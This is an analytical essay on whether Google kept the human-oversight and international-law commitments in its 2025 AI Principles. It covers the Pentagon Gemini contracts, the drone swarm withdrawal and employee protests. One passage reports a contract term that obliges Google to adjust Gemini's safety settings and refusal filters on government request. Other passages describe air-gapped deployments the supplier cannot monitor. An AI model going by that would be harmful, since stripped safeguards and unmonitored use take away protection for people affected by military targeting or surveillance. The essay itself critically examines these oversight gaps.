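# Whether Google kept the human-oversight and international-law pledges in its 2025 AI Principles

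## What Google promised in February 2025 and how to test it

Google's AI Principles are its published statement of how it develops and deploys artificial intelligence. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, issued them in June 2018 with a list of applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons. Google removed the list on 4 February 2025. It now promises human oversight, due diligence and feedback mechanisms, in line with international law and human rights. People disagree about whether Google has kept that promise in its dealings with armies and security agencies, and much of the disagreement is about what the promise means.

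### From Project Maven to the rewrite

The principles came out of a dispute between Google and its employees over one military contract. In 2017 the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has since renamed the Department of War) started Project Maven to bring machine learning into military intelligence. Google supplied AI for analysing drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the work in April 2018 and dozens resigned the following month, according to Kelleher (2018), in *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*. The employees wrote in an open letter that "Google should not be in the business of war". Google decided not to renew the contract, and on 7 June Pichai published the principles.

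Pichai set out seven objectives and then four bans. Google would not design or deploy technologies likely to cause overall harm, weapons whose principal purpose is to injure people, surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms, or technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights. He called the principles "concrete standards that will actively govern our research and product development". He said Google would continue to work with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Engadget's *Google now thinks it's OK to use AI for weapons and surveillance* recalls that he reportedly told staff he hoped the principles would stand "the test of time". But a later edition of Google's *AI Principles* closed with a line saying that the list of bans "may evolve".

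Tiku and De Vynck, in *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance*, used an archived copy of Google's site to show that the bans were still there on the Thursday before the rewrite. They were gone the following Tuesday. James Manyika, Google's senior vice-president for technology and society, and Demis Hassabis, who heads its laboratory Google DeepMind, explained the change in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. They wrote that since 2018 AI had grown from a research topic into a general-purpose technology that billions of people use, and that bodies such as the G7 had published common frameworks for it. They also pointed to a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments that share democratic values should together build AI that "supports national security".

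The spread of AI does not explain why Google dropped its ban on weapons in particular, though it may well be a reason to revise a list from 2018. Competition comes closer to explaining it. By the end of 2024, OpenAI had agreed to develop technology for the Pentagon with the arms maker Anduril, and Anthropic was offering its models to US defence agencies through the contractor Palantir, so Google's bans made it an outlier. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who had worked on emerging technologies at the Pentagon, told Tiku and De Vynck that the update made sense because it reflected "the new reality". Manyika and Hassabis did not mention that Google had dropped any bans.

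### The two texts side by side

The table sets Pichai's text of 2018 against the current version of Google's *AI Principles*.

| Subject | June 2018 | February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Human control | AI "subject to appropriate human direction and control" | "appropriate human oversight" |
| Complaints | opportunities for "feedback, relevant explanations, and appeal" | "feedback mechanisms" |
| Overall harm | a ban, with an exception where benefits "substantially outweigh the risks" | development and deployment where benefits "substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
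| Weapons | a ban where the "principal purpose or implementation" is injury to people | no clause |
| Surveillance | a ban where it violates "internationally accepted norms" | no clause, only a general line on privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | a ban on technologies "whose purpose contravenes" their widely accepted principles | oversight, due diligence and feedback "to align with" those principles |
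| Harmful uses by others | a promise to "limit potentially harmful or abusive applications" | safeguards to mitigate "unintended or harmful outcomes" |

Much of the 2025 wording dates from 2018. Google had already promised appropriate human control then, and the phrase about widely accepted principles of international law comes word for word from the fourth ban. Google also dropped some smaller commitments without much notice. It once promised explanation and appeal to people harmed by its AI's decisions, and now promises them only "feedback". The earlier phrase "direction and control" also suggests that someone commands the system, while "oversight" might mean only that someone watches it.

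The larger change is in how Google applies the standard of international law. A ban requires Google to turn down work with a prohibited purpose, whatever the benefits. The 2025 wording commits Google to procedures meant to meet a standard. Google can therefore keep its promise to the letter even if a customer uses its AI unlawfully, and it can build a weapon if the project passes those procedures.

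The old text is easy to overstate. The first ban contained an exception for cases where benefits outweighed risks, and that balancing survives almost unchanged in the new text. The fourth covered only technologies whose *purpose* was unlawful. A cloud service or a general language model has no such purpose, so Google could have sold either to almost any army without breaking the ban. Kelleher noted at the time that it was unclear which weapons the second ban covered. In 2025 Google clearly gave up its refusal to build weapons and certain surveillance tools as such. The new sentence is not limited to purpose and could be read as covering a technology's effects too.

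Google does not seem to have changed the sentence since. ConductAtlas, an automated service that tracks companies' published terms, captured the same wording on 24 September 2026 and had recorded no change to the page as of its latest capture, on 21 October. Google wrote in its *Progress Report* (February 2026) that the principles continue to guide its work. According to Turner's *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Hassabis later insisted that they "haven't changed". That is true of the text since February 2025 but plainly untrue of the text since 2018.

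### What the sentence leaves open

The commitment is a single bullet point under the heading "Responsible development and deployment". Google promises "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms". The stated purpose is alignment with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, as well as with social responsibility and "user goals".

Google doesn't say who judges what is "appropriate", so in practice the judgement is left to Google. *Google's new principles on AI need to be better*, a 2018 human rights commentary in The Conversation, raised the same problem with the original principles, objecting that Google had promised appropriate human control without explaining "who decides what is appropriate and on what basis". It proposed human rights impact assessments and independent review, neither of which is in the 2025 text.

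It is also unclear whether Google means oversight by its own staff, the user, a military commander or an outside body. Google's *Progress Report* gives examples of the first two. Its experts oversee the testing of advanced systems, and when its Gemini model acts for a user in the Chrome browser, the user must confirm a payment or social media post before it goes through. Google lists that confirmation under "mandatory human oversight". This is a sensible safeguard for shopping, but in a military contract it would make the customer its own overseer. An officer could control the software by confirming each step, without anyone outside the chain of command having control over the officer.

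The same difficulty arises with "user goals", which may conflict with human rights when the user is an army that wants to find targets faster or a police force that wants to follow a crowd. Google has not written down which takes priority. The phrase is harmless in ordinary product design, where it means that an assistant should do what its user asks.

The bullet point has no subject, so it is not entirely clear what is supposed to align. Human Rights Watch took it to be Google's AI products, while the human rights centre at New York University's Stern business school took it to be the company's due diligence. Tiku and De Vynck paraphrased the bullet point as a promise that Google's technology "is used in line with" international law, which is a much stronger commitment than either.

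### A narrow and a broad reading

These differences reduce to two readings of the commitment. Read narrowly, it governs how Google builds, tests and releases its systems. Read broadly, it also covers what customers do with them, so Google would have to take some care over whom it supplies and on what terms.

A fair amount of evidence supports the narrow reading. The introduction to the bullet point describes a cycle "from design to testing to deployment to iteration", and Google uses similar language on its public policy site, where responsible deployment runs from early research to monitoring after launch. The procedures in the *Progress Report* fit this reading. A forum at Google DeepMind approves model releases, other reviews cover the applications built on the models, and the monitoring for misuse concerns "our consumer products". Google also dropped the 2018 objective that its AI should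 "be made available for uses that accord with these principles", along with a list of factors for judging likely uses. Even in 2018, Google reportedly explained its soft wording on harmful uses by saying that it could not control everything people do with its AI.

On the other hand, international law would be a strange standard for a product launch, because its rules on the use of force have little to do with a chatbot unless someone uses it in war. Manyika and Hassabis wrote that Google would "stay consistent with" those principles, which is firmer than "align with", and that it would always weigh the benefits and risks of "specific work". They also wrote that Google would consider whether its "engagements", meaning deals with customers, call for custom development or rely on widely available technology. An undated shareholder text on a platform of PRI, a network of investors, quotes Google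 as committed to assessing new AI "projects, products and deals", with human rights due diligence as part of the process. If Google checks deals for their effect on human rights, it has accepted some responsibility for what the customer does.

Google could settle the question with a short public statement. On 19 February 2025, Senator Edward Markey and two other senators wrote to Pichai, quoting the pledges and asking for "a detailed description of how Google plans to uphold these commitments" by 7 March (Senator Markey's office, 2025). If Google replied, it does not appear to have made the reply public.

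The broad reading is the better one to test. The narrow reading would leave little to argue about, since nobody seriously disputes that Google reviews its product launches, and it would give the words "international law" no practical meaning. Still, the broad reading is an interpretation that Google has never explicitly accepted.

### The first objections

Human rights groups responded within days. Human Rights Watch's *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* criticised Google for promising to align with human rights "without explaining how". The organisation conceded that outsiders could not tell how far Google had followed the old principles. But employees could at least cite those principles when they objected to a project. They can do much less with a text that rules nothing out. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating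 From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called the new reference to human rights "almost meaningless". The centre asked Google to justify the change and describe its safeguards in detail.

Amnesty International was more concerned with what Google could now sell. In *Google's shameful decision to reverse its ban on AI for weapons* (2025), Amnesty researcher Matt Mahmoudi listed mass surveillance, drones for semi-automated strikes and software that generates targets. He called on Google to restore the bans and on governments to pass binding rules. Lilly Irani, a professor and former Google employee, doubted that much had been lost. She told Tiku and De Vynck that the original principles had also invoked international law, and that the US government had routinely broken those limits.

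A Google spokesperson declined to answer Tiku and De Vynck's specific questions about weapons and surveillance and referred them to the blog post. Fortune (2025) reported that Google also referred the news agency AFP to the post. The company's defence therefore consists of what Manyika and Hassabis had already written and their reminder that Google's terms of use prohibit illegal use of its services.

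The critics are right that one could hardly ever prove a breach of "align with". But the same sentence also promises due diligence, human oversight and feedback mechanisms, which are easier to test. Any given deal either had a review beforehand or did not, and the same is true of a human check on the system and a channel through which objections can have some effect.

### Five questions for each case

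1. **Does the contract bind the customer to human control?** Google has no engineer in the command post, so on the broad reading it can secure oversight there only by getting the customer to agree to it. A binding clause would state which acts need a person's decision and what Google may do if the customer ignores it. A sentence about shared intentions would not be enough.

2. **Can Google see or stop a use?** A restriction is worth little if the supplier cannot find out whether the customer observes it. For consumer products Google has usage logs and reports from users. On a government's closed network it may have neither, and to stop a use it needs both the legal right and the technical means.

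3. **Did Google review the deal before signing?** Due diligence has to come early enough for the answer to be no. It matters who carried out the review and whether they had the power to refuse. Companies rarely publish such reviews, so silence alone does not prove that none took place.

4. **Can objections change the outcome?** In 2018 they did, and Google gave up Project Maven. The rewrite of 2025 was a poor start by that measure. In the Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025), the union's president, Parul Koul, complained that Google had acted without input from employees or the public.

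5. **Is the standard international law, or only the customer's own law?** The law of armed conflict requires an army to tell civilians from fighters and to avoid excessive harm to civilians. A government may consider a strike lawful under its own statutes when lawyers elsewhere regard it as a breach of those rules. Google's ban on "illegal use" does not settle whose law counts, and neither does the phrase "any lawful government purpose", the reported scope of the April 2026 amendment that allows Gemini on the Pentagon's classified networks.

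## The Pentagon contracts and who controls how Gemini is used

Google's main AI contract with the Pentagon began as an order for prototypes. On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's office for digital technology and AI (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to Google at signing, about one per cent of the ceiling, according to the award notice reprinted in HigherGov's *Other Transaction Agreement HQ08832590013* (2025). The notice describes the prototypes as being for "warfighting and enterprise domains". Google's own account, *Google Public Sector awarded $200 million contract* (Kelly, 2025), discusses efficiency and "enterprise systems" but does not mention warfighting.

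The contract is an "other transaction agreement", a flexible type that falls outside the usual rules for federal purchasing. Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract* that a supplier under such an agreement has only the rights and remedies it negotiated, because no standard dispute procedure applies by default. Any control Google wanted over the use of its models therefore had to be written into the agreement.

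Gemini reached Pentagon staff through GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial AI models for unclassified work. The Pentagon launched it in December 2025 for its three million personnel, according to GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. Alex Turner, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, told colleagues in February 2026 that Google had reportedly accepted "all lawful purposes" for unclassified work and removed some of the model's restrictions. If those reports were right, Google had conceded this central term before it signed any agreement for classified use.

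The phrase "any lawful use" came from an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), which Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defense, issued on 9 January 2026. He ordered officials to put that language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. He also wrote that the department must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman reads this as covering the technical safeguards inside a model as well as the contract terms. One of Hegseth's priority projects was to build AI agents for work ranging "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

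Google seems to have asked for limits. OECD's *Google Negotiates Pentagon Deal for Gemini AI with Safeguards* (2026), a digest of press reports from mid-April, describes talks over contract terms "aimed at preventing misuse". By then Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms, and Hegseth had labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Google and the Pentagon signed the classified amendment on 27 April, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

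On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to put commercial AI on its classified networks: Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reports that it added Oracle a few hours later. Some of the eight were still settling the details. Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained to Hegseth in July that Congress had received no contract terms beyond the general permission for lawful use. She wrote that the Pentagon's evidence of success was that 1.3 million employees had used its AI, and she asked for the full text of all eight agreements.

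### The four reported terms

Neither side has published the classified amendment. Its wording comes from The Information, a technology news site that relied on one person familiar with the deal. Shah (2026), in *Google signs classified AI deal with Pentagon, The Information reports*, relayed the wording for Reuters, which could not verify it. A Pentagon official later confirmed the "lawful use" language, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026). Google has confirmed amending its contract. The other terms below come from the original report, which is consistent with Google's public statements.

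The first term, on scope, lets the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose", so the only firm limit is the law, and the government is the first to interpret it. Tillipman notes that the government is often the only interpreter at the moment of use, since a supplier's remedies arrive months or years later. The law can also permit more than people expect. Legal experts told Nolan for *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (2026) that US agencies can legally buy personal data from commercial brokers and feed it to an AI system. That could amount to mass surveillance of Americans without breaking any statute.

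In a second clause, the parties agree that the system "is not intended for, and should not be used for" mass surveillance within the United States or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". The condition is worded very much like the 2025 commitment, and Google again leaves "appropriate" undefined. It is also unclear whether the condition applies only to weapons or to surveillance as well. If it applies to both, the clause would permit mass surveillance of Americans with appropriate human oversight. The clause does not cover surveillance of foreigners.

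The same clause adds "including target selection" in parentheses, which may matter more than the reference to weapons. A Google researcher told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and too large to run inside a drone. For now, an army is more likely to use them to sift intelligence and propose targets, work that the phrase in parentheses at least covers.

Third, the agreement does not give Google "any right to control or veto lawful Government operational decision-making". Few people would want a software company to make military decisions, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff, "You do not get to make operational decisions." The word "lawful" leaves Google free in theory to object to an unlawful order, but Google would first have to know about the order.

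Under the last term, when the government asks, Google must help adjust its safety settings and the filters that make a model refuse certain requests. Some adjustments would be harmless, since a filter designed for the public might refuse to discuss explosives with a bomb disposal team. But the duty seems to extend beyond such cases. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal think tank LawAI, told Nolan that Google has to remove any safeguard that prevents the government from doing something lawful that it wants to do.

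### Why "should not" may bind nobody

Lawyers usually write "shall" or "shall not" in a contract to create a duty. "Should" normally expresses a recommendation, which a customer can ignore without breaking the contract, and "not intended for" describes a purpose. The experts Nolan consulted concluded that the clause places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. In a post on X, Turner called it "aspirational language with no legal restrictions".

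The clause may still have some value, because the parties did "agree" to it and Google could cite it in a dispute over the contract's purpose or when objecting to a request to loosen a filter. Some other part of the unpublished text might also give it legal force. But under the reported terms, if the Pentagon wanted to use Gemini to select targets without proper oversight and considered this lawful, Google would have no veto and might have to help remove the safeguard that prevented it.

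### The duties the Pentagon already has

A serious argument in Google's favour is that American officers must obey the law whatever a supplier's contract contains. The Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act apply to domestic surveillance. The Pentagon also has its own detailed policy on weapons, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023.

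The Department of Defense's directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must follow the law of war, and testers must check that it works in realistic conditions. Most autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. These obligations are firmer than anything in the reported amendment, and they fall on the people who make the decisions. A company that distrusts its own ability to judge military operations might reasonably leave that judgment to them.

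However, the directive's phrase "appropriate levels" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer decides where and when to switch on a weapon that then picks its own targets. The Pentagon kept the phrase in 2023, and CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a centrepiece of the US position on autonomous weapons at the United Nations. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for missing a chance to clarify it. Warren asked Hegseth how his department decides what is appropriate, and pointed out that no US law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons.

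The directive may apply least to the military use for which Gemini is best suited, because it excludes autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A language model that ranks targets for an officer is arguably an office tool, even if the result is lethal. *Defining Autonomy*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that treating a software kill chain as a weapon in its own right would require a new definition.

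The policy can also change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how he would limit the risks if the new version reduced testing or commanders' ability to exercise judgement. The Pentagon's duties are real, but Google cannot enforce them, and the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Google.

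### What The Intercept's lawsuit produced

Some of the contract papers became public in September 2026, after The Intercept, an investigative news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act. It obtained more than 400 pages on the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, though the government had blacked out large parts. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes the July 2025 agreements and some later amendments.

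The papers show that Google was to work more closely with the Pentagon than an ordinary supplier would. Google agreed to inform the Pentagon's strategy on advanced AI, brief it on the "AI tactics and techniques of adversaries" and lead seminars on "responsible AI". The Pentagon could in turn share benchmark data and brief the company on military missions and threats. Under all four contracts, the models were expected to undergo "iterative refinement" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The companies were also to forecast the risks of their own products. This is a form of due diligence, but Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute told The Intercept that it was a conflict of interest.

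The Intercept found that OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", while none of the Google or xAI documents has one. However, it was comparing OpenAI's contract for classified networks with Google's earlier documents, because the government had not yet handed over Google's classified amendment. The missing section is therefore weak evidence about what that amendment contains. The government also redacted OpenAI's section in full, so it is unclear whether it gives the company any oversight. Google did not comment.

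### What Google can see through an API

Google says that it gives the Pentagon "API access" to its models. An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model and receive answers. In an ordinary commercial arrangement, the requests go to Google's servers, where Google can log them, scan them for misuse and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. The Next Web reports that the deal covers API access and no custom models, which is a meaningful limit on what Google builds. API access also sounds like a limit on use, because people associate an API with a provider that can monitor requests.

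Classified networks are different because they are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the public internet. Turner guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's secure computing cluster that provide a Gemini API to other machines there, with no link back to Google. The military would literally have API access, but Google would see none of the requests.

The guess is plausible, because Kelly wrote in the July 2025 announcement that Google's air-gapped cloud had clearance for secret and top secret data, so Google already sold the kind of equipment that Turner describes. But Google's spokesperson said that access would include models "on Google infrastructure". This might mean data centres that Google runs, where staff with security clearances could monitor some of the traffic, or it might equally mean Google's own hardware in a sealed military facility. An air gap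 cuts a system off from the internet, but a cleared Google employee could still work on site if Google had a contractual right to put one there. None of the reported terms includes that right.

### OpenAI's terms

OpenAI's deal shows that a supplier could ask for more than Google did. OpenAI says its models run only in the cloud, its cleared personnel stay involved, and it can run software to check whether the Pentagon has crossed its red lines. It also says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety mechanisms, whereas Google agreed to adjust its mechanisms on request, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. After a public backlash, OpenAI added that its system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance" of US persons. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, told Nolan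 that Google's agreement appeared "strictly weaker".

That seems right on the published evidence, but OpenAI's terms also have gaps. Tillipman warns that the word "intentionally" could nullify the prohibition, because an agency might collect data on Americans as a by-product of some other task. The text also refers to laws that the government interprets. And OpenAI has released only part of its contract, so unpublished clauses may override the published ones. Its technical controls probably offer more protection than its wording, since they could stop a use as it happens, but it is not clear what would happen if they blocked something the Pentagon considered lawful.

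### Google's defence against the first two questions

A Google spokesperson told the Washington Examiner that the company is proud to belong to a "broad consortium" of AI and cloud companies that support national security. The spokesperson said Google's classified and unclassified work for government agencies includes logistics, translation for diplomats, vehicle fleet maintenance, cybersecurity and the protection of critical infrastructure. The spokesperson also called providing API access to commercial models on industry-standard terms "a responsible approach", and said Google stands by a "private and public sector consensus" against using AI for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons that lack "appropriate human oversight". Kent Walker, Alphabet's president of global affairs, wrote in a memo to staff that "staying engaged with governments" would help democracies benefit from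 responsible technology. He was replying to employees who opposed the deal, according to The Verge's *Google defends allowing US military use of AI for classified operations* (2026), which cites the Financial Times.

Much of Google's defence is fair. Translating cables and maintaining vehicles are useful jobs, and a democracy's armed forces will use AI whether or not Google sells it to them. Supplying a general model is different from designing a weapon. But the jobs on Google's list are only examples, and the reported scope of the contract is far wider. "Industry-standard" is a weak defence because Hegseth had ordered that standard in January. The appeal to a consensus repeats the contract's "should not" without making it any more binding.

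The contract, as reported, does not bind the customer to human control of weapons. That control depends instead on US law and Pentagon policy, which may well be enough in many cases, but Google did not secure it. This counts against Google on the broad reading of the 2025 commitment. The duty to adjust filters is awkward for Google even on the narrow reading, because changing a model's safeguards is Google's own work on its own system.

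Google probably cannot see much of how Gemini is used on an isolated network, though the set-up is secret and this is an inference. The reported terms do not give Google a right to stop a lawful use. Google might be able to end the contract, but Tillipman notes that it could do so only after the use had occurred, and that termination may not be available in wartime. She cites a Washington Post report that the administration would use "government powers" to keep Anthropic's model if the company tried to withdraw it.

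Google has one other source of leverage. Hegseth wants new models within 30 days of their public release, so the Pentagon depends on Google for updates, and Google could withhold the next one. That would be risky, because Trump's June order tells agencies to end contracts with firms that show a "repeated pattern of conduct" at odds with the order's policy, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). And if Turner is right about the servers, the version already installed would keep running.

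## The drone-swarm withdrawal and Google's internal review of military work

The best evidence that Google can refuse military work is its withdrawal from a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop technology for voice-controlled, autonomous drone swarms. Google told the US government on 11 February 2026 that it was pulling out. It had submitted its proposal a few weeks earlier and was among the successful entrants. The decision followed an internal ethics review, according to records cited in Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

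The Pentagon wanted software that turns spoken commands into digital instructions for coordinating the drones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal but exits $100 million drone swarm*. A person would still give the orders, but how much they control would depend on the order. An order to search a valley leaves the drones to choose their routes, while an order to attack the vehicles in that valley might leave them to decide what counts as a target.

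It is not obvious what Google's reviewers objected to. BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms* notes that OpenAI, xAI and Palantir also got past the first round. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Made Pitch in Drone Swarm Contest During Pentagon Feud* (2026) reports that even Anthropic submitted a proposal while arguing with the Pentagon over its own red lines.

Google officially attributed its withdrawal to a lack of "resourcing". A spokesperson later said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective". Either reason could be true, or could be a polite way to refuse an important customer. According to Bloomberg's records, the review came before the withdrawal, but that doesn't prove the review caused it. Nobody has published the reviewers' names or conclusions.

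Most likely, though, the review influenced Google's decision to withdraw. Turner, who resigned over the classified deal and has little reason to flatter Google, concluded that the company has "an ethics review with teeth that bite, at least sometimes". The review came after Google had entered the contest but before it was committed to building anything, early enough to count as due diligence.

### How Google describes its reviews

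Google's *Progress Report* of February 2026 describes both its launch reviews and a council of senior managers and Alphabet board members. The council advises on the long-term risks of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. Before releasing Gemini 3, Google gave the UK AI Security Institute early access to the model and obtained assessments from independent evaluators.

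This is a serious programme for product safety, but only a launch triggers it. Google can sell an existing model to a new customer without launching anything, and its description of its governance does not mention defence customers. Experts who approve a model for public release may not have considered how an army might use it.

The main evidence of a separate check on military deals comes from a DeepMind staff meeting in January 2026, which Business Insider reported on in March from a recording. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice-president of global affairs, told staff that Google had a "robust process" for evaluating defence partnerships against the AI Principles, according to a summary by Claw Times, a minor news site. He said the "north star" was whether "the benefits substantially exceed the risks". TechSpot also quotes Lue as saying that the company was "leaning more" into national security work,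 though Claw Times attributes that phrase to Hassabis.

Lue's description leaves out who conducts the evaluation and whether they can refuse a deal. It is also unclear whether the classified amendment went through the process. It may well have, but staff had only management's assurance that it did.

DeepMind's leaders had earlier hoped that an independent ethics board would govern how its technology was used. The board met only once, according to TIME, and Google soon replaced it with the AI Principles.

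### Weighing uses that nobody has named

Turner's main objection to Lue's test is that Google cannot weigh benefits against risks without knowing what the Pentagon will do with Gemini. Taken literally, this would rule out much ordinary business. A lorry maker sells to an army without knowing every journey its lorries will make, but it can still reasonably judge what the army will mostly carry. Google can do the same with a language model. Most military use of Gemini is probably paperwork, and a reviewer could fairly conclude that better paperwork has large benefits.

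The objection is much stronger for rare and severe uses. The harm from a single bad strike might outweigh the benefit of many well-written memos. A careful reviewer would normally attach conditions to the sale and then monitor what happened. Under the classified amendment, Google probably can't do either, so if the reviewers guessed wrong, they may never find out.

The drone contest was easier to judge because the Pentagon had said what it wanted. But the contract's terms allow "any lawful government purpose", so the Pentagon could in principle still use Gemini to turn spoken orders into drone instructions. It could cite the person giving the orders to satisfy the contract's reference to "appropriate human oversight". A review based on a project's stated purpose may therefore reject a narrow project but approve a broad licence that permits the same use.

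Google could reply that its engineers would have had to make the swarm work, whereas with Gemini they supply a model and others decide how to use it. This has some merit, but the distinction resembles the purpose test in the bans that Google deleted, and the 2025 commitment has no such limit, at least on the broad reading. The argument that someone else would supply the Pentagon if Google refused doesn't help Google much either, because that was equally true of the drone contest.

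### Hassabis's defence

Hassabis gave the fullest defence of Google's position soon after the rewrite, in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said Western democratic values were under threat and Google was "duty bound to be able to help" where it was uniquely suited, giving defences against cyber and biological attacks as examples. He still opposed lethal autonomous weapons, though he noted that some countries were building them. He said he was "very comfortable" that Google had the right committees and senior people to think through the trade-offs.

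"Our values and our intent has not changed," he told Axios. This is a defensible claim about the people in charge, who may have the same aims as before but prefer judgement to fixed rules. It is not defensible as a claim about the principles themselves. Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that Hassabis also called the principles unchanged, even though Hassabis had co-written the post announcing the new text.

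The duty to help elected governments is a good reason to do some military work, but it doesn't settle which work to do or on what terms. Google left the drone contest and remained a Pentagon supplier, so a company can evidently decline one project and still help an elected government. Refusing the Pentagon's general terms would have been riskier, as Anthropic had discovered. Hassabis's argument would be more convincing if he acknowledged that pressure.

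Hassabis's position is also awkward because in 2018 he, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean and DeepMind as an organisation signed a public pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. Whether selling a general model to an army breaks that pledge depends largely on what counts as "support", which the pledge does not define. One could argue that such a sale does not count, but Turner finds this evasive, given that the Pentagon wants autonomous weapons and Google has given up its say over lawful uses.

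### The letter and the signing

Employees had been objecting for two months before the deal. In late February, Turner and some friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any agreement that crossed "basic red lines". Dean then signed an amicus brief, a filing in which outsiders advise a court, in support of Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon. The New York Times reported in March that the Google signatures on the brief had made some officials fear that the company might back out of a contract, as it had with Project Maven.

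They had less effect on Google. Senior managers kept telling Turner that the leadership would not sign an "all lawful use" deal. A DeepMind researcher gave a similar account in Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers*. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, said the main response to employees' concerns had been to encourage them to trust the leadership, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*.

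On 27 April more than 600 employees wrote to Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. The signatories included more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice-presidents, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). About a third of them withheld their names from the public for fear of retaliation. The employees argued that on classified networks harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the power to stop them". They also wanted Google to disclose its existing Pentagon contracts and set up a standing ethics board that included employees, according to a Decrypt report cited in Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026).

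Bloomberg reported that Google signed the deal at 4 p.m. the same day. Nobody could have given the letter serious thought in that time, although management had heard its arguments before. Google did not tell its staff that it had signed, and Turner found out from a group chat at 11.45 that night. Transformer reports that an internal newsletter sent that day included a note from Kent Walker supporting a "consensus" on the lawful use of AI, without mentioning a deal.

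Walker replied to the employees in a memo the next day, writing that Google had "proudly worked with defense departments since Google's earliest days". He offered no change of policy and no further transparency, according to *Google Defends Pentagon AI Deal After Employee Protest* (Miller, 2026). The letter had about a thousand signatures by early May, but one DeepMind researcher told Nolan that many staff still hadn't heard of the deal.

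The demand to refuse all classified work would have excluded harmless projects as well as dangerous ones. Turner thought this was the wrong place to draw the line, but he signed because he considered it better than no line. Google could reasonably have rejected that demand and still answered the others.

### Turner's framework

Turner had a more detailed alternative. He wrote a 25-page proposal in his own time and later published a general version of it as *A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts*. It has two red lines:

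- **Human control over force.** An identifiable person must make an independent judgement about each engagement. A system fails this test if it produces targets too quickly for anyone to evaluate them properly, even with a human nominally in charge.
- **No untargeted profiling.** Agencies may not use the company's AI to turn bulk data into profiles or risk scores of people who are not already under specific investigation. This covers data that an agency buys commercially.

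Turner would allow logistics, translation and defences against incoming missiles. Any use that touched a red line would have to run in a cloud where the company could monitor and suspend it. On air-gapped networks, the company would provide only models from which engineers had removed the general ability to pick targets or profile people. Current techniques may not be able to do this, because skills that help a model summarise a report also help it rank the names in it.

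A seven-member review body would check contracts against these standards. Four members would come from AI research and two from the company's public-sector business, and the seventh would be an independent expert from outside those groups. The body would normally have ten working days to assess a sensitive contract before signing. It could not block anything, but all AI staff would receive a yearly report on how often the leadership had overridden its findings. Management would have to give 30 days' notice before changing the body's structure.

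Turner's proposal was more modest than a ban, and it would have made due diligence much easier to verify, at least for employees. The public would still have learned little, because he wanted legal privilege to protect the body's deliberations. He also wanted the chief scientist to appoint its members, which would have made the body depend heavily on one person. Turner conceded that the Pentagon would have refused his terms, and he thought Google should then have turned down the work.

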